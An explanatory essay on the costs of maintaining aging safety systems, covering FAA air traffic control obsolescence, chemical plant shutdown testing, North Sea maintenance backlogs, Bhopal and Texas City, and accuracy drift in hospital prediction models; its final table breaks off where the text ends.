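In January 2023, a computer failure halted departures across the United States. The FAA then rated all its air traffic control systems from A (least sustainable) to E (no problems). GAO compared the FAA's list with planning documents and interviewed officials. It excluded 43 systems that belonged to the Defense Department or concerned buildings, leaving 138.

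| Rating | Meaning | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Unsustainable: significant shortfalls in upkeep funding or capability, and for A also in spares | 51 (37%) |
| C | Potentially unsustainable: possible shortfalls, but money available to refresh the technology | 54 (39%) |
| D or E | Better than C | 33 (24%) |

Of the 105 systems rated A to C, 58 were critical to the safety and efficiency of air traffic. The FAA had installed 73 of the 105 more than 20 years earlier, 40 of them more than 30 years earlier and six more than 60 years earlier.

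A system's age doesn't reliably show whether it is obsolete or hard to maintain. The 17 critical systems that most concerned GAO had a median age of 30 years, but three were less than ten years old, including one that was two. The ratings measure whether the FAA has the money, parts and skills to maintain a system, so an "unsustainable" system may still work well. The FAA also rates its own systems, and a poor rating helps it argue for more money.

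The FAA planned to finish replacing or modernising three of the 17 systems in 2030, seven in 2031, two in 2034 and one in 2035. The other four had no project. GAO wrote of waits of up to 13 years, but the latest date in its table is 11 years after the review. Across 11 large projects, the FAA expected to take an average of 12 years and 8 months to finish installation. At that pace, it would have to start replacing a system with a 20-year life when the system was about seven years old.

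The FAA planned to repeat the ratings every year, and a 2024 law required it to report to Congress on its outdated systems by February 2026. But GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (September 2026) still cites the 2023 ratings.

### How obsolescence uses up the budget

Obsolescence usually starts when a manufacturer stops making parts. By the FAA's count, parts were hard to find for 61 of the 105 systems. Repairs then take longer because technicians have to dismantle spare units for components or wait for someone to make a new part. The people who know the equipment also retire, and the FAA had trouble finding staff with the right expertise for 62 systems. For one of these, most of the experienced staff had left, and the few who remained were eligible to retire or soon would be.

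Slow repairs can do a lot of harm even if old equipment breaks down no more often than new equipment. Suppose a radar fails after every 2,000 hours of operation on average. If a repair takes 8 hours, the radar is out of service for

8/(2,000 + 8) = 0.4% of the time

or about 35 hours a year. If technicians have to wait for parts and the repair takes 72 hours, the radar is out of service for 3.5% of the time, or about 304 hours a year.

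Slow repairs weaken backups even more. If a second radar of the same type covers the same area and the two fail independently, both are out of service at the same time for about 8 minutes a year when repairs take 8 hours, and for nearly 11 hours a year when repairs take 72 hours. In January 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general drew attention to failures of both primary and backup communications, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news service.

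Longer repairs also cost more, which leaves less money for new equipment if the budget is flat. Suppose an agency has 20 old radars. Each costs $3m a year to maintain, rising by 5% a year after inflation. A new radar costs $20m to buy and $1m a year to maintain. The agency pays for maintenance first and spends the rest on new radars. For simplicity, a half-paid radar counts as half replaced.

| Yearly budget | Left for new radars in the first year | Result |
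|---|---|---|
| $100m | $40m | All 20 replaced in the 8th year |
| $80m | $20m | All 20 replaced in the 20th year |
| $70m | $10m | Maintenance exceeds the budget in the 6th year, with fewer than two replaced |

On the $80m annual budget, the agency spends about $1.57bn over 20 years. With $100m a year it would have spent only $1.03bn, because its costs would have dropped to $20m a year once it had replaced every radar. These totals are undiscounted, and discounting would narrow the gap.

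### What the FAA spends on upkeep

The FAA's upkeep costs are harder to total than the example suggests because they come out of two budgets. The operations budget covers technicians' pay and day-to-day repairs. The capital budget, called "facilities and equipment", covers both buying new systems and refreshing old ones.

In GAO's 2024 review, 42 of the FAA's 64 modernisation projects, or 66%, were meant to refresh technology, buy more of the same equipment or keep it running. Only 18, or 28%, would provide new systems or capabilities, and the FAA had not classified the other four. The shares of spending could be quite different.

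NewsNation's *FAA has achieved 16% of air traffic upgrade goals* comes closer to giving upkeep's share of spending in dollars. It reports that, according to the FAA, roughly half of the funding approved by Congress had been spent on basic repairs. But the FAA was also planning to commit $6bn of its $12.5bn to radar and telecommunications upgrades, so "repairs" may include a lot of new equipment, in which case the figure overstates upkeep.

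The budget for NextGen, the FAA's previous modernisation programme, stayed at about $1bn a year from 2012 to 2023. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so by the end the same budget bought roughly a quarter less.

### The new replacement programme

In May 2025, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Congress provided $12.5bn that July, $9bn for systems and $3.5bn for buildings. The first phase covers communications, radar, weather and training systems, and the FAA aims to complete it by December 2028. The second phase would replace the automation systems for about $10.2bn, not counting buildings, but has no start or completion date.

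The FAA has made quick progress on the simplest part, replacing old copper telephone lines with fibre-optic cable. By May 2026, it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 lines. By mid-November, 68% of the copper network had been replaced, according to the administration.

The costs are much less certain. The FAA estimated that the equipment for phase one would cost $10.6bn, which is $1.6bn more than Congress had provided for systems. In September 2026, FAA head Bryan Bedford told lawmakers that the whole phase would cost $16bn, according to AVweb's *Bedford*. The FAA is covering the shortfall from its facilities and equipment budget, which also pays for refreshing older systems, so some of that work may now be delayed.

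The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in April that officials wanted another $20bn to complete the project. By October, Duffy was asking for $50bn. Lawmakers from both parties have asked for an itemised account of that sum, and some pointed out that the FAA still had billions left to spend. Bedford replied that many of the remaining bills weren't due yet.

GAO found that the FAA had no reliable life-cycle cost estimate for the programme. The FAA's figures left out government costs, most of the operating costs of phase one and everything in phase two. If yearly upkeep came to 5% of the purchase price, maintaining $10.6bn of equipment would cost $530m a year. Retiring the old systems would offset some or all of this. Without an estimate, Congress can't tell whether the operations budget will have to grow to maintain equipment bought from the capital budget.

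### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures nationwide because of a fault in its telecommunications network. The trouble started during work to replace an old copper telephone line at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The line was due to be discontinued, so the FAA couldn't keep using it.

According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, Bedford gave Congress the preliminary findings on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the company that runs the network, had tried and failed to install a new router in October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line that kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

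Older air traffic control equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radio and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. The problem began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time, and flights resumed at 8:15 pm. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

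L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent switch from copper to fibre, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (Travel Noire, 2026) reports that on 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation of the company's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight.

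Duffy also stressed that all the equipment that failed was old, and he used the outage to argue for more funding. Age is only part of the explanation, because the new router started the flood. According to the FAA, the outage required both fragile old equipment and a bad installation. The January 2023 shutdown had a similar mix of causes, as the system that failed was more than 30 years old, but the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files.

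The FAA already had procedures to make network changes safer, which it introduced after a router caused a smaller outage in 2009. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* quotes Bedford: "I don't think those have been effective." It isn't clear whether people had stopped following the procedures or the procedures were inadequate from the start.

### The case for keeping old equipment

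Supporters of the old systems can point to their safety record. Bedford called the system "extremely safe" in an interview for *FAA chief vows fast time-table to reform U.S. air traffic control systems* (Shepardson, 2026), though he added that this safety came with inefficiency and inconvenience. FAA officials also told GAO that they had enough backups to avoid a catastrophe. When equipment fails, controllers can keep aircraft on the ground, so poor upkeep affects passengers mostly through delays, much as it affects rail passengers when train protection breaks down.

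But the safety record comes partly from years when technicians could still get parts and experienced staff were at work, so it is weaker evidence of how the same equipment will perform when a repair takes days. A ground stop also doesn't help aircraft already in the air, whose pilots still need working radios and controllers who can see them.

The FAA's record of replacing old equipment is a stronger argument for keeping it. In 1982, the agency expected its first comprehensive modernisation plan to cost about $10bn and deliver its full benefits by the late 1990s. By 1995 the estimate had reached $36bn, and in 2003 GAO reported that the work was far from complete.

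NextGen, which began in 2003, was meant to replace ground radar with satellite navigation and digital communications by 2025. The FAA now expects to finish no earlier than 2030. The agency had spent at least $14bn on the programme by 2022, and in 2023 GAO reported a projected cost to government and industry of at least $35bn through 2030. By the end of 2024 the programme had delivered only about 16% of its expected benefits, according to Reuters' *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling* (2025), which cites the inspector general's review.

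A failed replacement also adds to upkeep costs, because the FAA has to maintain the old system after paying for the failed attempt. The FAA cancelled a new voice system for controllers after years of delay, which pushed the upgrade back by a decade or more, according to Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*. View from the Wing's *After 20 Years And $40 Billion, Air Traffic Control Modernized Nothing*, a blog post on the same review, reports that maintaining the 40-year-old equipment will cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

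The current programme compresses a 15-year renewal of radar and telecommunications into three years. This should shorten the period of expensive upkeep, but it requires more installations at once, and each one can go wrong. GAO found that phase one had 11,389 separate project schedules and no single plan combining them, so different crews could be scheduled at the same site without coordinating their work.

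These overruns are a good reason to replace equipment more carefully, but a weak reason to keep it indefinitely, since parts and skilled staff will become scarcer. As a precaution, the FAA could keep each old system running until its replacement has proved reliable. In the radar example, keeping every old radar for an extra year would add about $77m to the 20-year cost of $1.03bn, far less than the $530m lost by replacing them too slowly. The FAA would still have to test the connections between old and new equipment, because the November failure began there.

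## Chemical plants and offshore platforms

A safety shutdown system in a chemical plant can be broken for years before anyone notices, because it only acts when something goes wrong. Engineers therefore have a method for deciding how often to test these systems, which also shows what a plant risks by testing them less often.

### Hidden faults

A safety shutdown system has a sensor that measures something such as the pressure in a tank, a logic unit that determines whether the reading is dangerous, and a final element, usually a valve, that cuts off the supply. If the valve on a gas line rusts in the open position, gas still flows as it should and nothing in the control room looks unusual. The operators learn of the fault only when somebody tests the valve, or when the pressure rises and the valve doesn't close.

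Other faults are obvious. If the valve closes by mistake, production stops and the operators look for the cause. That costs money but doesn't leave the plant unprotected.

A "demand" is an occasion when the system has to act. Engineers rate the system by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it is broken when a demand occurs.

### The price of testing less often

For a system with a single channel (one sensor, one logic unit and one valve), the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

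λT/2

where λ is the yearly rate of undetected dangerous faults and T is the test interval in years. Just after a test, the system works. After a time t, the chance that a fault has appeared is about λt, so it climbs from zero to λT just before the next test. A demand can come at any moment, so what matters is the average, which is half of λT.

The formula assumes that faults appear at a constant rate and are rare enough for λT to be well below 1. It also assumes that demands come at random times, that every test finds every fault, that repairs are immediate, and that testing never damages anything.

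Suppose a plant's shutdown system develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, so the fault rate λ is 0.02 per year. The plant needs the system once every ten years, and each test costs £5,000.

| | Test every year | Test every three years |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cost per year | £5,000 | £1,667 |
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Unprotected events per year | 0.001 | 0.003 |

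Testing every three years saves about £3,300 a year and adds 0.002 unprotected events a year. The change therefore saves money overall only if an unprotected event costs less than about £1.7m, which is the saving divided by the extra events. That is a low figure for a fire or explosion at a chemical plant. Under British law, companies are also expected to spend beyond the break-even point on safety.

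The plant's own experience would be little help in judging the change, because its chance of going 20 years without an unprotected event is 98% with yearly tests and still 94% with tests every three years.

The same reasoning gives the cheapest test interval. If a test costs C, the plant has d demands a year and an unprotected event costs L, then testing costs C/T a year and the expected loss is dLλT/2 a year. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

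T = √(2C/(λdL))

| Cost of an unprotected event | Cheapest test interval |
|---|---|
| £1m | 2.2 years |
| £5m | 1 year |
| £50m | 4 months |

The appropriate test frequency rises with the square root of an accident's cost, so an accident that costs 100 times as much calls for tests only ten times as often. A plant can therefore choose a sensible interval without a precise estimate of what its worst accident would cost.

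Safety standards sort systems into broad bands, which can hide the effect of a longer interval. *Reducing Project Lifecycle Cost with an Integrated Safety Lifecycle Suite* (Hildenbrandt and van Beurden, 2017) lists the bands of the international standard for process plants. The lowest runs from 0.01 up to 0.1, so the system in the example would stay in it even though its risk had tripled.

Testing also involves paperwork. Hildenbrandt and van Beurden, whose company sells software for this work, estimate that without such software, writing the test instructions for one safety function takes three hours and entering that function into a maintenance database takes six. For 50 functions, that is 450 hours, not including the tests themselves.

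### Two channels

Plants often install a second channel so that either one can shut the process down. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time t is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval. In the example, this average is 0.00013 with yearly tests and 0.0012 with tests every three years. Tripling the interval makes failure nine times as likely, compared with three times for a single channel, but two channels are still much less likely to fail than one.

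Real channels are rarely independent. They may share a power supply, or the same technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly on the same day. If one fault in ten disables both channels, the probability of failure with yearly tests rises from 0.00013 to about 0.0011, and most of the remaining risk comes from the shared faults. This is why the model by Yuan and colleagues for scheduling maintenance in chemical plants includes components that several barriers share. A cut to the maintenance budget may similarly weaken every barrier in the plant.

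### Tests that miss faults

A technician might check that a valve starts to move without checking that it closes tightly. If a test finds only a share c of the faults, the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the equipment after N years. The probability of failure becomes

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λN/2

The table uses the same fault rate as before and assumes replacement after 15 years.

| Share of faults the test finds | Test every year | Test every three years |
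|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| 80% | 0.038 | 0.054 |

Under yearly testing, a system is nearly four times as likely to fail if the test misses one fault in five than if it finds every fault. Frequent testing is also less valuable with the weaker test. Testing every three years instead of every year then adds 0.0016 unprotected events a year, compared with 0.002 for a test that finds every fault, so an event would have to cost about £2.1m, rather than £1.7m, for yearly testing to break even.

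Improving the test may therefore be a better use of money than repeating it. A 95% test every three years gives slightly better protection than an 80% test every year. In the example, the plant could pay up to £15,000 for each thorough test without spending more than it does now.

Maintenance can also cause faults. *Economic Justification for Better Maintenance in a Safety System* (2017) lists imperfect repair, wrong calibration and faulty installation among the human errors that make safety systems less reliable. If one test in 200 leaves the system disabled until the next test, the probability of failure rises by 0.005, however long the interval between tests. The grease on Alaska Airlines' jackscrew dried out because of this kind of error, when mechanics signed off a task they had not done properly.

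### When tests and repairs are late

A maintenance backlog can delay tests or repairs, and both delays raise the probability of failure. If a yearly test always happens six months late, T is 1.5 years, and the probability of failure in the example rises from 0.010 to 0.015. If tests are on time but each repair waits six months while the plant keeps running, the probability rises by λ times the delay, or 0.010, which is twice the increase from equally late tests.

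Operators at least know about a fault that is waiting for repair, so they can lower the pressure, post somebody to watch a gauge or stop the process. Whether they do so matters as much as how long the repair is delayed.

### The North Sea, 2004 to 2014

Oil and gas platforms in the North Sea offer an unusually long record of maintenance backlogs. Low oil prices and cost cutting in the 1990s led operators to employ fewer people offshore and do less maintenance, according to Drilling Contractor's *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. Structures and equipment deteriorated, and in 2002 structural or equipment failures directly caused two deaths.

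In 2004, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, began Key Programme 3, a three-year inspection programme. It covered nearly 100 installations, according to Offshore's *Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (2007). HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* reports that teams of three inspectors rated each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green for compliance.

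Inspectors found the plant in poor physical condition at more than half of the sites, and also found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). Powell, writing for a forum of offshore regulators, reported that companies poorly understood how decaying equipment not classed as safety-critical could affect a major accident.

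A follow-up in 2009 found good progress, but the progress did not last. The next table shows the average safety-critical backlog per installation, based on industry figures from OE Digital's *Tackling the backlog*.

| Hours per installation | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | 500 | 2,200 |
| Corrective maintenance | 750 | 2,700 |
| Deferred maintenance | 700 | nearly 4,000 |
| Total | 1,950 | 8,900 |

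The 2014 total is about a year's work for five full-time employees. Lack of money can't fully explain the growth, because much of the growth happened while oil sold for about $100 a barrel. High prices may even have discouraged operators from stopping production for repairs.

### What the backlog figures count

Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), the industry's trade association, now publishes the backlog every quarter. OEUK's *Q2 Health and Safety Dashboard* (2024) counts hours of safety-critical work in four groups: preventive maintenance (scheduled work such as tests), corrective maintenance (repairs to known faults), and the work of each kind that operators have deferred. It gives a total and an average per installation.

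Operators may formally defer a maintenance job if they have assessed the risk, according to the minutes of a 2021 meeting of regulators, companies and unions (OMAHAC, 2021). A deferred job can therefore be safer than a missed one, but the equipment is in the same condition either way.

Companies can lower part of their count of outstanding maintenance jobs without doing the work. After HSE served a notice on the operator Apache over its maintenance, the company said it had added resources and reduced its "non-deferred" work orders, according to The Press and Journal's *Health and safety chiefs slam North Sea firm for poor maintenance*. That number falls when a crew finishes a job but also when a manager defers it, so the total including deferred work is a better measure.

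Even the full total counts hours of overdue work regardless of how dangerous the delay is, so ten hours of overdue painting add as much to it as ten hours of overdue valve tests. An average also doesn't show how large the backlog is on the worst platforms. Energy Voice reports that some have had tens of thousands of hours outstanding since the pandemic.

### The latest North Sea figures

The pandemic kept maintenance crews off many platforms, and the backlog peaked afterwards. A member of the 2021 committee said Covid was not to blame because the backlog had already been growing. HSE board member Ken Robertson later told an industry conference that the backlog was still well above its earlier level and that there was "the potential for a major accident", Energy Voice reported.

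The backlog of safety-critical preventive and corrective work fell by only 4% in 2022, according to Pinsent Masons' *Reports shine light on offshore oil and gas health and safety*. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports another decrease in 2024. The May 2025 minutes in OMAHAC's *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee* (2025) show a slight rise in the last quarter of 2024, when winter weather limits work offshore. Wilson (2025), in *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee*, recorded in November 2025 that the backlog had fallen again over the summer.

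Some doubt that the problem is shrinking. At the May meeting, the RMT union said that companies were not doing the backlog work and that its members were afraid to raise concerns. HSE ranks operators by backlog and puts the poorest performers in a "red category". A minister told Parliament that HSE had served improvement notices as a result of its backlog reviews and targeted inspections (Timms, 2025, *Offshore Industry*).

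HSE's inspections provide a check independent of the industry's own count. In 2024, inspectors gave 477 scores across 102 installations, and 30% were poor or worse, according to a training company's summary of HSE's annual report (Moore, 2025, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*). Inspectors identified 616 breaches, and maintenance was the most common subject. They identified 1,083 in 2022, but these counts depend on how many platforms HSE visits and what it looks for. HSE inspects poor performers more often, so the 30% probably overstates the problem across the industry.

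Oil and gas leaks are closer to the accidents that maintenance is meant to prevent. HSE attributes 60% to 65% of these leaks to the condition of the equipment. The provisional counts below are sums of the quarterly figures in OEUK's *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026).

| Severity | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 65 | 48 |
| Significant | 27 | 19 |
| Major | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 92 | 67 |

The fall in the total is probably too large to be chance alone, but the fall in significant leaks could easily be chance. HSE also found that some operators had failed to report leaks correctly, which makes small changes harder to interpret. Some sizeable gas releases in 2024 received a lower severity rating because of where they happened or because they were unlikely to escalate.

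In 2024, OEUK reported fewer hours of overdue maintenance, but HSE recorded more leaks than in previous years. Damage from earlier neglect may take years to appear, or operators may have cleared the easy jobs first. Either way, a falling backlog is weak evidence that platforms have become safer.

HSE has meanwhile become concerned about the systems that spray water or foam on offshore fires, which are hardly used between emergencies. It has taken enforcement action over their performance. In November 2025 it was about to send every operator a questionnaire to choose which platforms to inspect in 2026.

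### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The contents heated up, and about 40 tonnes escaped over the city. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, reports that at least 3,800 people died immediately. Many thousands more died or became disabled in the following years.

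The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, in which the American company Union Carbide held a majority stake. It was losing money. Broughton reports that by 1984 it was making pesticide at about a quarter of its capacity, and that in July the company told local managers to prepare it for sale. A 1985 report by international trade union federations found that the maintenance crew for the methyl isocyanate unit had shrunk from six people to two.

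Several systems should have prevented or limited a release.

| System | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold so that any reaction starts slowly | Off since June, with the coolant removed |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby; accounts differ on whether it worked once operators started it |
| Flare | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected while a corroded pipe awaited replacement |
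| Water spray | Knock down escaping gas | Worked, but could not reach the top of the vent |

Union Carbide's own investigators reported in 1985 that the refrigeration was off and the flare was out of service, so these facts are not in serious dispute. If the refrigeration, scrubber and flare could each contain a release alone, and each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together once in 1,000 times. With two of them switched off, the chance of an uncontained release would rise to one in ten.

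How the water got in is disputed. Indian government scientists led by Varadarajan studied the accident in 1985. Many later accounts hold that water from a pipe-washing job leaked through valves and connecting pipes into the tank. Union Carbide says an angry employee connected a hose directly to the tank to spoil the contents. Kalelkar (1988), in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, defends this account in detail. He says the washing water would have had to pass several valves, including one that was closed, and that investigators later found a connecting pipe dry. He also cites a witness who found a pressure gauge missing from the tank the next morning.

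Kalelkar worked for a consulting firm that Union Carbide had hired, and some of his evidence came from interviews long after the event. His objections to the pipe-washing account still need an answer, because they concern valves and pipes and don't depend on who paid for the study. But nobody has stood trial for sabotage, and in 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former Union Carbide India officials of causing death by negligence.

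The sabotage account would change who was to blame for the water, but it would not explain why the protections were out of service. They were meant to deal with a reaction in the tank, whatever started it.

Even working equipment might not have been enough, because the release was far larger than the scrubber or flare could handle. Refrigeration would probably have slowed the reaction and given the operators more time, but it could not have made so much water harmless. Storing a large quantity of the chemical was also a choice, which better upkeep would not have changed. Investigators established that maintenance had lapsed on several protections at once, but not how many lives those protections could have saved.

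### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance when they overfilled a tall processing tower. Hot, flammable liquid flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency discharges that vented straight into the air. The drum also overfilled, and the liquid shot out of its stack and exploded, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2025). The accident killed 15 people and injured 180. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* reports that all those who died were in or near work trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

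Both hidden and known faults contributed to the accident. The board found in its final report in 2007 that the tower's level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and that a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Before the restart, workers had reported problems with the gauge, with the glass window for checking the level by eye, and with a pressure valve. BP started the unit without repairing them. In the terms of the earlier example, these repairs were late and the plant ran without adequate precautions.

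The board traced the refinery's condition to its budget. BP acquired the site when it merged with Amoco, and in 1999 its chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, much of the equipment at Texas City was already in disrepair. The cuts reduced the number of operators, the training budget and the upkeep of equipment. In late 2004, BP executives set a "challenge" to cut the 2005 budget by another 25%.

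Managers had plenty of warning, because BP's own audits and investigations had already identified many of the problems behind the accident (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). BP did respond before the explosion, but many of its measures were meant to make workers follow procedures and to reduce everyday injuries (CBS News, 2006, *Report Chides BP Over Fatal Fire*). Reducing injuries such as falls and burns does not necessarily make an explosion less likely.

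BP accepted that the accident was preventable and said its findings were generally consistent with the board's, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. But it disputed the claim about budget cuts. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that a BP spokesman said the company's investigation had not identified funding or budget decisions as root causes.

The record firmly supports the board's claims that BP cut spending, that the equipment was in poor condition, and that workers restarted the unit with faulty instruments. It is harder to show that a larger budget would have prevented this accident. Managers could have delayed the restart or moved the trailers at little cost, and they might have done neither even with more money. BP's own investigation is weak evidence against the board's view, though, because the company had an interest in finding that its budget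 was not to blame.

The board also criticized two kinds of saving. Cutting training and repairs lowered the cost of upkeep, and keeping the 1950s blowdown drum avoided the cost of buying something safer. Even if perfectly maintained, the old drum would still have vented into the open air.

One of the board's 26 recommendations from Texas City remained open in March 2025, according to BTW Media. The board wanted the US workplace safety regulator to require companies to review the safety effects of changes in budgets, staffing and organisation, as they already do for changes in equipment. In such a review, a company could calculate that cutting a quarter of the tests on single-channel shutdown systems increases the average interval between tests by a third, and with it the chance that each system will fail when needed, also by a third.

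## Monitoring AI models in hospitals

A prediction model in a hospital, like a rusted shutdown valve, can fail without anyone noticing. It uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of, for example, death or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and alerts staff when the risk is high. If it misses a high-risk patient, staff get no alert, just as they would for a low-risk patient.

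### How models lose accuracy

Drift is the loss of a model's accuracy as patients, users or practices change after the model is built. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a change in patients at one hospital, where the first wave brought fewer planned operations and sicker surgical patients.

Changes in record-keeping can also make AI models suddenly less accurate. UW Health, an American hospital system, uses software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. After a change to a template, the accuracy of the software's diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%, according to *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of 12 hospital AI projects.

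Successful treatment can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of those cases, only 20 patients deteriorate. An evaluation based on patient records would then count 20 correct alerts instead of 40, although the model's predictions were no worse.

Finally, staff may stop responding to the model's alerts even if it stays accurate. Nurses have reason to ignore alerts if they find nothing wrong with most of the patients they are sent to check.

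### Two models in the pandemic

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, so that doctors remember to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* (January 2025) reports that a routine check found the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, said the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy. The study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), suggests that sudden changes in how people used health care may have caused the decline.

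A much larger study covers the US Veterans Health Administration, which scores more than 5 million veterans on their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to the patients, treating the top tenth of scores as high risk.

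| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans flagged as high risk | 10% | 10% |
| Veterans who died or entered hospital | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of those veterans the model had flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Flagged veterans who died or entered hospital | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The model kept picking out the same share of the veterans who died or entered hospital (third row). The share of its flags that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3% (last row), which meant about 18,000 more false positives. Nearly all of that fall came from the lower rate of deaths and admissions, because the model always flags a tenth of veterans, and more of those flags must be wrong when fewer veterans die or enter hospital. Kolla and colleagues link the drift to changes in the model's inputs, such as clinic visits and laboratory results, but removing those inputs did not reduce it.

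Retraining the model would therefore have done little for the Veterans Health Administration, but flagging fewer people might have helped. A hospital that tracks only one measure of accuracy can easily choose the wrong fix.

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Other models decline even without a pandemic. *From surveillance to intelligence*, a review of AI for tracking drug-resistant infections, cites a laboratory classifier that lost accuracy over 18 months without retraining. A yearly check may be enough in stable periods, but a hospital also needs one whenever it changes its software, laboratory or treatments.

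### Epic's sepsis model

Some models perform poorly from the start. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside test in which the model did much worse than Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's score ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several such tests. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

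Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and compared it with the old version, which kept running in the background on the same patients. The table shows the range across the four systems, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

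| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score (0.5 is a coin toss) | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, and its results roughly match Epic's own tests. But it still flags four to eight patients for each one who has sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, that would mean more than 4,000 false positives in about a year. Spending five minutes on each would take nurses over 300 hours, and repeated alerts for the same patient would add to that.

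Each hospital also has to set its own alert threshold. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed to send an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts.

Wong and colleagues collected their data right after each system switched to the new version, so the results don't show how well local training lasts. Many hospitals haven't done the work of installing the new version, so their patients don't benefit from it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1.

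### The recurring work

| Task | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Collect outcomes | Find out which patients died or deteriorated, and match them to the model's predictions |
| Check accuracy by patient group | Compare predictions with outcomes by age, sex, ethnicity and ward |
| Recalibrate | Adjust the scores or the alert threshold when predicted risks no longer match actual rates |
| Review alerts | Count how often staff act on alerts, override them or ignore them |
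| Retire the model | Withdraw it and move staff to whatever replaces it |

Checking patient groups separately matters because a model can perform well on average but fail for one group. Stanford's hospital audited a model from Epic that predicts death within a year. The model flagged 28 of 105 cancer patients whom doctors considered likely to die, but only 2 of 22 Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "other".

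Retiring an AI system also takes work. Wang and Wang describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia that launched a staff chatbot in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025 because few people used it and other systems did the same job. While the chatbot ran, departments updated its content on top of their normal work, and the hospital paid for licences, secure hosting and support.

### Hours and money

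*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account of the effort involved. The Stanford team checked Epic's model in three departments and a Stanford model in two of them. They asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years, and compared the answers with the models' predictions. They also logged the hours each task took.

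| Department | Models checked | Hours | Hours without revising code and slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 1 | 145 | 100 |
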